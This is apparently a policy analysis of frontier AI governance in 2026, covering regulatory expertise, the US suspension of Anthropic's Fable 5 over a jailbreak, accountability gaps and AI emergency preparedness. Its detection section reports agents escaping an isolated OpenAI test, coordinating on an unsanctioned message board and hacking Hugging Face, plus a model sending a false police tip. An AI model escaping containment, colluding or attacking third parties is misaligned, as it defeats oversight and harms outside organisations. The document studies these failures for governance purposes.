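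Outsourcing makes the lack of technical expertise worse. When Pahlka worked with California's unemployment agency in 2020, none of its 5,000 staff understood how all its computer systems worked together, though many understood the process for buying a replacement, which had been going on for eleven years. An agency in that position relies on its suppliers to tell it what it needs, so it never learns enough to see that it should hire technical staff of its own.

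Pahlka wants legislators to ask what is stopping an agency from doing its job before they give it new orders. The obstacle may be mundane. One agency had almost no flexibility over its spending, so she suggested a fund it could draw on as needs arose. She also contrasts the tax service, which built a popular filing tool with its own developers, with the Education Department, which relied on rigid contracts and botched a new student aid form. These examples are well chosen but not a systematic sample, and the two projects differed in other ways. The mechanism is still convincing, because it requires only cautious managers who cannot judge technical work.

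Something similar could happen in AI regulation. An inexperienced official who checked a developer's work against the EU's code of practice might insist on a separate test for all 13 capabilities and all 9 tendencies, even those that mattered little for that model. The developer's best people would then spend their time on paperwork. Officials who oversee a powerful company can also make the opposite mistake and accept whatever it gives them. Inquiries into aircraft certification and bank regulation found more of this deference than of excessive strictness.

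### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

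The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the information reached different FAA teams in fragments. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had fewer than 50 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that certified planes on the FAA's behalf.

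More engineers at the FAA might not have been enough. In its final report in September 2020, the House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. Still, an engineer who understood MCAS would have been more likely to ask how quickly pilots responded to it.

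California's approach to frontier AI has a similar weakness, because developers write their own frameworks and the state sees mostly summaries. But the FAA was delegating a power it already had, since it could have refused to certify the plane and had detailed standards for judging it. California's experts would start from a weaker position, because the state has no power to approve a model before release and no comparable standards exist. The FAA had also relied on delegation for decades while flying became far safer, so the case does not show that delegation is always a mistake.

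### Basel II

Basel II was an international agreement on bank regulation, published in 2004. It allowed large banks, with their supervisors' approval, to use their own models to work out how much capital they needed as protection against losses. In simplified form, the minimum was

capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Suppose a bank has lent £100 in mortgages. With a risk weight of 50%, it needs £4 of capital. If it uses its own model to persuade the supervisor that the right weight is 15%, it needs only £1.20. The bank therefore gains a lot from an optimistic model, and the supervisor has to be skilled enough to spot one.

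Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, at the end of June 2007. In July the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend, explaining that the approval had left it with surplus capital. In September it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The House of Commons Treasury Committee severely criticised the FSA in *The run on the Rock* (2008). The FSA's internal review found that too few people had been supervising the bank and that turnover among them had been high.

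Northern Rock failed because it could no longer borrow the short-term money it depended on, a danger that the capital formula did not measure. Its failure therefore does not prove that the FSA approved a bad model. The FSA's mistake was to treat a good result on one measure as evidence that the bank was sound. A government could easily make the same mistake with an AI model that passes its cyber tests.

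In 2013 the Basel Committee, which had drawn up the agreement, produced better evidence about the models themselves by comparing how 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Differences between the models could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. Most of the banks were within 1 point, but a supervisor who looked only at the published ratios could not have identified the outliers.

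In 2017 the committee set a rule that the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure that a standard formula gives. This floor is crude, but it limits the damage when supervisors fail to spot a bad model. The shared minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber capabilities would serve a similar purpose for AI.

AI differs from banking in the evidence available to supervisors. Bank supervisors can check a model's predictions against years of records of loan defaults. Nobody has such a record for catastrophes caused by AI, so even excellent officials would have much less to check a developer's estimate against. Banks also hold capital that absorbs some of the loss when a model is wrong, but neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires AI developers to hold anything similar.

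## Who must act on a test result and who answers for it

An official who understands a test result may still have no say over what happens next. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* offers a way to check who has that say. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, needed a definition narrow enough to establish whether the European Union had an accountability deficit. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament or a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

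Suppose a government laboratory finds that a new model could shut down a hospital's computers, and the developer releases it anyway. The laboratory answers for the quality of its test, usually to the department that funds it. The developer ought to answer for the release, but a laboratory that tests models under a voluntary agreement can do little more than publish what it found. The minister answers to parliament for acting or failing to act, but this also depends on publication, since parliament can't ask about a result it hasn't heard of.

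### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private groups and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

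Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that the government learned of it almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

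The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a deadline of 90 minutes. That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

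Executive Order 14409, then ten days old, gave officials no power to stop a release, so Lutnick relied on export law. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds he cited. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Commerce had apparently never used the 2018 power before. Export control experts doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access.

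The technical case for the order was weak. Anthropic later repeated Amazon's work with other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but more than 100 security experts and executives made much the same point in an open letter, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

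The administration's complaint went beyond the jailbreak. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. Officials also told Axios that Anthropic should have waited for the executive order's new clearinghouse before releasing Fable. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Both sides may have been sincere, since nobody had settled which office could give approval, and the executive order did not require approval.

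Formally, the decision belonged to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people the president listens to, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI czar David Sacks and several business leaders. Politico named seven officials who took part in the first discussions, none of them from CAISI. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the models were already offline.

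### Reopening access and clearing GPT-5.6

Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to find a way for Anthropic to restore access. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

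Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards at this stage and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that the government had just treated as a threat to national security. But the only public account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was different. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners and gave officials their names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. Altman did not object to extensive testing but wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking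 the customers", as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The executive order's framework was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It called the limited release a "short-term step".

CAISI then ran additional tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The public launch followed on 9 July. Transformer's judgement that CAISI was only "peripherally involved" is hard to reconcile with these tests unless testing and deciding were separate jobs, which they probably were. Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) noted that week that the government was still drawing up criteria for which models the new process should cover. Nobody outside the process therefore knew what would have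 made GPT-5.6 fail its review.

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence behind it | What the public got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12 June) | Commerce Secretary | Amazon's report | A letter that Reuters saw |
| Allow Mythos 5 for chosen partners (26 June) | Commerce Secretary | Two weeks of talks with Anthropic | A second letter, quoted in the press |
| Lift all controls (30 June) | Commerce Department | A new classifier, which CAISI tested | Lutnick's post on X and Anthropic's account |
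| Delay GPT-5.6 (26 June) | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI's preview for officials | OpenAI's blog post |
| Clear GPT-5.6 (by 7 July) | Commerce Department | Extra CAISI tests | Press reports and OpenAI's post |

Bovens would find no forum in these decisions. Lutnick announced in a post that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable, but the post did not include the analysis (quoted in Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Congress deliberately exempted most decisions under the 2018 statute from the usual federal rules on public consultation and court review. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, worries that one-off decisions of this kind can add up to a system of regulation that nobody designed or debated. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, called it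 "ad hoc, transactional policymaking," as quoted in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

The best defence of the order is its speed. Officials acted about a day after Jassy's call, and if the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos could do, holding a public consultation first would have been absurd. But a government can act first and publish its evidence a few weeks later. The episode also counts against the view that test scores dominate American policy. Officials took two models off the market because of a chance remark on the telephone, and the tests seem to have mattered mainly when officials wanted a reason to allow them back.

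### CAISI's silence and its new audience

CAISI could not publicly correct anyone's account. In the week after Trump signed the executive order, officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials complaining that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI and other companies spoke up for CAISI. A national security memo from the same period mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention CAISI.

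Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News, and CAISI had still not resumed publication in November. Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But a total halt seems excessive, because UK AISI publishes scores and test conditions without revealing the attacks.

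The halt also removed most of CAISI's influence over companies, none of which has to act on its results. CAISI could embarrass a developer in public or advise a decision-maker, but since June it has only been able to advise.

The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former government officials, that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may have changed little, because Lutnick had already invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI in April, a Commerce official told The Information in a report relayed by Reuters. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes.

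Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support this view. CAISI had technical knowledge but no part in the decision-making, and direct access to the White House might have led somebody to ask whether older models could do what Fable had done. The UK AISI has that kind of access, because one of its senior officials also advises the Prime Minister.

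UK AISI still publishes. If CAISI instead reports only to the White House, the people who receive a test result also decide whether to act on it, and nobody else can tell when they ignore one. Resuming even short public summaries would fix much of this without a reorganisation. An informal reporting line also makes it hard for Congress to establish who gave CAISI an instruction, because no document records the relationship.

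### Ways to make a result count

The most direct remedy is a statute that lets a public body block a release. The European Commission has had this power since August. While protesting against the June order, Anthropic said the US government should have this power too, under a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

When a regulator is small, the effect of its power to block a model's release depends heavily on what happens if it doesn't act. If a company may release a model unless the regulator objects, an overworked regulator will let almost everything through. If the company has to wait for approval, the same regulator will hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Failures under the first rule are easy to miss, while delays under the second anger companies and probably lead to a bigger budget for the regulator.

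A blocking power also needs a standard for what is serious enough to block. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft one for jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

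Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on effort, since by Anthropic's account it was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The June proposal left open how to combine the scores, so a case like this could get a high or low overall score. Anthropic intends to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. A government could use the same questions, but it should set the weights itself, because every company drafting the standard has products that the standard could take off the market.

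Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's analysis of the law. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests in its safety framework and then did what it promised, which summaries sent to a state office do not show. But an audit does not force a company to change anything. The Great American AI Act, the House draft under which CAISI would license auditors, would require frontier developers to be audited but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

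Liability applies after harm has occurred. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026). In such a case, an alarming test result that the company had ignored would be excellent evidence against it. This gives developers a strong reason to act on bad results, but also a reason not to look for them. Liability therefore works better alongside a duty to test, which SB 53 does not clearly impose.

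All of these measures can apply to one model at a time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating the companies that build the most advanced models, with a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Such a trigger would still cover a large developer whose efficiently trained models fall below a compute threshold. Regulating the company would also cover matters that no test of a single model reveals, such as how the company protects its secrets or uses unreleased models internally.

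Company-based regulation would have suited the Fable case fairly well. The government singled out two models for an ability that many others shared, when it would have been more useful to ask how Anthropic handled Amazon's warning. But this approach selects companies by their spending, which is also a proxy for risk. A small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would escape regulation, so some rule about the models themselves would still be necessary.

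### The dismissals at OpenAI

Whistleblower protection addresses test results that never leave the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. The listed recipients do not include METR or other private evaluators, although they do much of the outside checking.

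A dispute at OpenAI shows why this might matter. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) reports Korbak's account that he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

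An outsider who doesn't know what the researchers told METR cannot say who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information, and an evaluator with deep access will come across plenty of it. But an evaluator also relies on staff to mention awkward results that nobody asked about. If employees think a badly judged message could get them fired, they will stick to the approved answers, and the evaluation will be worse even if the company never intended that. Companies and evaluators could agree in writing, before the work begins, on what staff may discuss. A law could then protect anyone who stays within the agreement.

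### The White House accord

In September 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the commitments cover internal model evaluations, independent audits and board oversight. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord addresses accountability, at least on paper, because two of the three commitments concern who checks the tests and who inside the company hears about them.

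The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A company that signed could choose a friendly auditor, keep the report private and still say that it had met its commitments. CAISI would be the natural body to check, but its reports are no longer public and nobody has given it the job. The commitments therefore make companies answerable mainly to their own boards, whose members answer to shareholders.

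The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up after the accord, may fill some of the gap. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. It has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches. It can recommend a system of enforcement but does not enforce anything itself.

Nik Kairinos, who runs RAIDS AI, suggested to TechRadar that AI companies should scrutinise one another. The article objects that they all profit from keeping development moving. Amazon's discovery of the Fable jailbreak suggests that companies can still be good at finding one another's mistakes, but what happened next suggests that they should not decide how the government hears about those mistakes.

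### Three bills and Amodei's plan

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

The three proposals differ in what happens before the government blocks a model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have a strong power but little written guidance on when to use it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers wait for approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their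 models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in this industry.

Any of the three would have given the decision on Fable a proper legal basis, but would have left it with the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reported in its earlier article that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department for that reason. Moving it would not by itself protect the regulator from the White House. Fixed terms for its leaders and a duty to publish the reasons for its decisions would probably do more.

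In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This waiting period is the most original part of the plan. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days before a model reaches trusted partners, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Amodei's rule would give evaluators time to report before that use began.

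Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes a regulator that ends up serving the companies it regulates, often because they helped to write its rules. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily afford the assessments and embedded evaluators, which a smaller rival might not manage. Sacks had also warned in June that an overzealous testing process could slow innovation, whoever ran it.

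But the present system is also open to capture. In June the outcome for a company depended on which executives and advisers could reach the Treasury Secretary or the president, and a start-up would have had much less chance of reopening its case in two weeks. Published rules at least let rivals see what a company has asked for. The danger Sacks describes is a good reason to exempt small developers and to keep companies from choosing their own evaluators, but not to let decisions depend on personal access to officials.

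The politics are difficult. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stronger rules, counted the votes available in Congress after the November midterm elections. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might attract that much support, and Congress could attach money for CAISI to a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto.

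Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests asking company staff under oath whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Congress could also ask CAISI's researchers what they told the Commerce Department about Fable before 12 June, and ask Lutnick who read it.

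## Readiness to respond to an AI emergency

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the model and obeyed the order. Officials could not rely on either condition if a model escaped from its developer or a criminal group stole a copy. They would then need the ability, described by Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, to detect and prepare for time-sensitive threats to national security. People would have to notice the problem, alert the authorities, choose a response, contain the damage and restore normal operations.

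The four phases of China's Emergency Response Law are prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of dangerous capabilities belong in the first two phases. A developer does some of the preparation when it announces its tests, thresholds and safeguards in advance, and repeating the tests at set intervals can give early warning. Similarly, developers who sign the EU's code of practice estimate when their models will pass the highest risk level they have defined, which gives the authorities time to plan.

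This is a good reply to critics who treat testing and readiness as rivals. But a country needs fire escapes as well as fire-resistant building codes, and Zhang and colleagues say they are more interested in the codes.

### Detection

OpenAI took about nine days to notice that its agents had broken out of a test in July 2026. The fullest account of the delay is *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times.

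| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent tries to leave its isolated test environment at OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face writes on its blog that an autonomous AI agent system hacked it |
| 18 to 19 | OpenAI's staff find the evidence in their own logs |
| About 20 | The two companies discuss the attack for the first time |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

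Hugging Face had called the FBI before it heard from OpenAI. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. Earlier signs of trouble included notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been using an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

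No government appears to have detected any of this, and it is hard to see how one could have. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes seven warning signs of a loss of control, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Looking for most of them requires access to the developer's logs, and a scheming model will try to hide its scheming. Detection inside a laboratory therefore depends on the developer or on outsiders it lets in.

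Governments could do much more to spot AI failures. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, British criteria for reporting an incident cover the number of users affected, the duration and the area, but not whether a machine-learning system was involved. If the same model failed in the same way at a hospital and a water company, regulators could record two ordinary outages. The evidence proposes that regulators flag such cases and that UK AISI look for patterns and warn other sectors. Adding a question to a form would cost almost nothing, but UK AISI would need staff to read the answers.

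### Notification

The main laws on frontier AI differ in whom a developer must tell about a serious incident, how quickly, and what the recipient can do next. The Californian details below come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), and the European deadlines from Zhang and colleagues.

| Law | Recipient | Deadline | What the authorities can do |
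|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Pass the report on; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a failure to report |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state, which is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
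| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The Commission's AI Office | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, other limits for other harms | Investigate, impose fines, order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model |

California's choice to send AI incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services is sensible, because the office already coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. But SB 53 does not let the office order a company to shut down a model. The European AI Office has much stronger powers and less experience with emergencies.

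Suppose all three laws had covered the Hugging Face break-in, and their reporting periods had started on 18 July, when OpenAI's staff began to find the evidence. New York's deadline would have fallen on 21 July, the EU's five-day deadline on 23 July and California's on 2 August. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July and could have met all three deadlines, but the intrusion had ended on 13 July. Shorter deadlines would not have helped, because the reporting period starts only when the developer knows about the incident.

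A duty to monitor would have been more useful. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose its confidential information. California would also have to widen its definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers its failure to cover the attack a mistake.

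Much smaller incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The site marked the tip as spam, but nobody at the police department knew that an AI model had sent it until Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". None of the three laws is aimed at an incident this small, and a duty to report every stray message would overwhelm officials with paperwork. A duty to tell the affected organisation would be more reasonable, and would also have required OpenAI to contact Hugging Face.

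Companies can also choose what to include in a voluntary report. At an event described by LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI called voluntary reports insufficient after the summer's containment failures. Arnold wanted mandatory reporting combined with a power to investigate serious incidents. The power to investigate is more important, because most of the evidence in July was in OpenAI's logs, and investigators who had to rely on the company's account would not learn much.

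### Decision

In Britain, one government department normally leads the response to each kind of emergency. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, defended this arrangement before a parliamentary committee. He argued that departments hold the legal powers, and that a government concentrating everything in one place will struggle with the variety of crises it faces.

It is less clear who would lead the response to an AI emergency. The 2025 National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden event, but the science department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government for a loss of control. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied by pointing to research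 at UK AISI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, on the same site). Research is useful, but officials also need to know whom to contact in an emergency.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, proposes giving the safety institutes a formal role in a crisis, with matching funding. It calls on governments to establish the institutes in advance as credible public authorities and to define the conditions for using emergency powers, subject to democratic accountability. The institutes have the technical knowledge, but an institute that both judged the danger and gave the orders would be acting on its own evidence with nobody to check it. It would be safer to give the power to a government department and require it to hear the institute's advice before acting.

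In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published in September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the UK government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted by Gevao). It proposed a framework based on Britain's approach to biological security, in which the government would gather information about threats, reduce known ones, rehearse its response with the leading AI companies, and have strong legal powers over those companies during an acute incident. These powers would let ministers demand information, tell a company what to do and restrict access to a model.

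The report's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that officials who relied on decades-old laws might end up pulling levers and "finding that they're not really attached to anything". He presents preparedness as a policy for a country that cannot expect to control which models companies release, and must therefore assume that dangerous ones will be widely used. This makes the proposal attractive to a government that doesn't want a quarrel with Washington. But a British order to an American company might also have no effect unless the company had agreed beforehand to obey it or had a lot to lose in Britain.

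American planning is at an early stage. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST and CAISI to help incorporate AI into existing methods of incident response. Ten months after the plan appeared, officials from the two bodies were still "sketching the problem space", according to the subtitle of their presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026).

RAND, an American research organisation, has gone further on one kind of emergency, a loss of control. In October 2025 it published the case for a response plan and outlined what the plan should contain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reported on four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. The players wanted a detailed response plan to be in place before the crisis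 began. Real officials would probably feel the lack of one more, because players in an exercise know that a crisis is coming.

### Limits on emergency powers

The powers that make a fast response possible are also easy to abuse. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes that an AI emergency might justify exceptional powers but argues that legislators should restrict them now, before anyone is tempted to use them. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, and let a governor declare an emergency over almost any "man-made" threat to life or property. The governor may then be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

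Widespread fear of AI makes the danger greater. In a poll that Cato cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46% thought it significantly or moderately likely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several states limited their governors' powers only after the governors had used them. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Cato regards such late reforms as needlessly partisan.

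It proposes that a governor should need objective findings, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, before declaring an emergency. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless legislators approved it, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones.

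The time limit is a good idea. Although the federal order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was not a governor's declaration, a 14-day limit would have ended it on 26 June unless Congress had reviewed the evidence and voted to continue it. Instead, the remaining controls lasted until 30 June without a vote in Congress.

The requirement for objective findings is harder to apply. Cato says its reforms would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a crisis, but an independent body might need days to establish what happened. The state could let the governor act first and require the findings within, say, 72 hours. Cato would also rule out commandeering property, which is reasonable as long as the law separately allows an order to disconnect particular computers. California's recommendations for AI legislation in November already included ways for the state to respond to emergencies,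 according to Varona (2026) in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

### Containment

The most direct way to stop a runaway model is to turn off the computers it runs on. British MPs have proposed an amendment that would let the government order a data centre to shut down. According to TechRound, operators would have to install systems that let them comply, and would also have to take part in emergency exercises. They would receive notice where possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, they would have to set up monitoring before resuming work.

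These details matter more than the power itself, because an operator that has never practised a shutdown may not manage one in the middle of the night. The order would cover only data centres in Britain, though most of the computers that run frontier models are in the United States.

Officials will also hesitate to shut anything down if they don't know what depends on it. Japan's AI safety institute warns in its guidance on incident response (Japan AISI) that existing methods do not adequately handle systems whose reasoning nobody can observe. An operator that cannot tell how far a problem has spread may suspend everything. A government can prepare by finding out which banks and hospitals use the same model and whether they could work without it for a week.

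Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends protecting a model's weights in advance. One reason to do so is that shutting down the developer's computers achieves very little once thieves have copied the weights.

An emergency may also spread across borders faster than diplomats can coordinate a response. When xAI's Grok was producing sexualised deepfakes, each country acted on its own timetable and under its own laws, according to Just Security. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour contact network, but it serves only the convention's members and covers only particular kinds of police cooperation.

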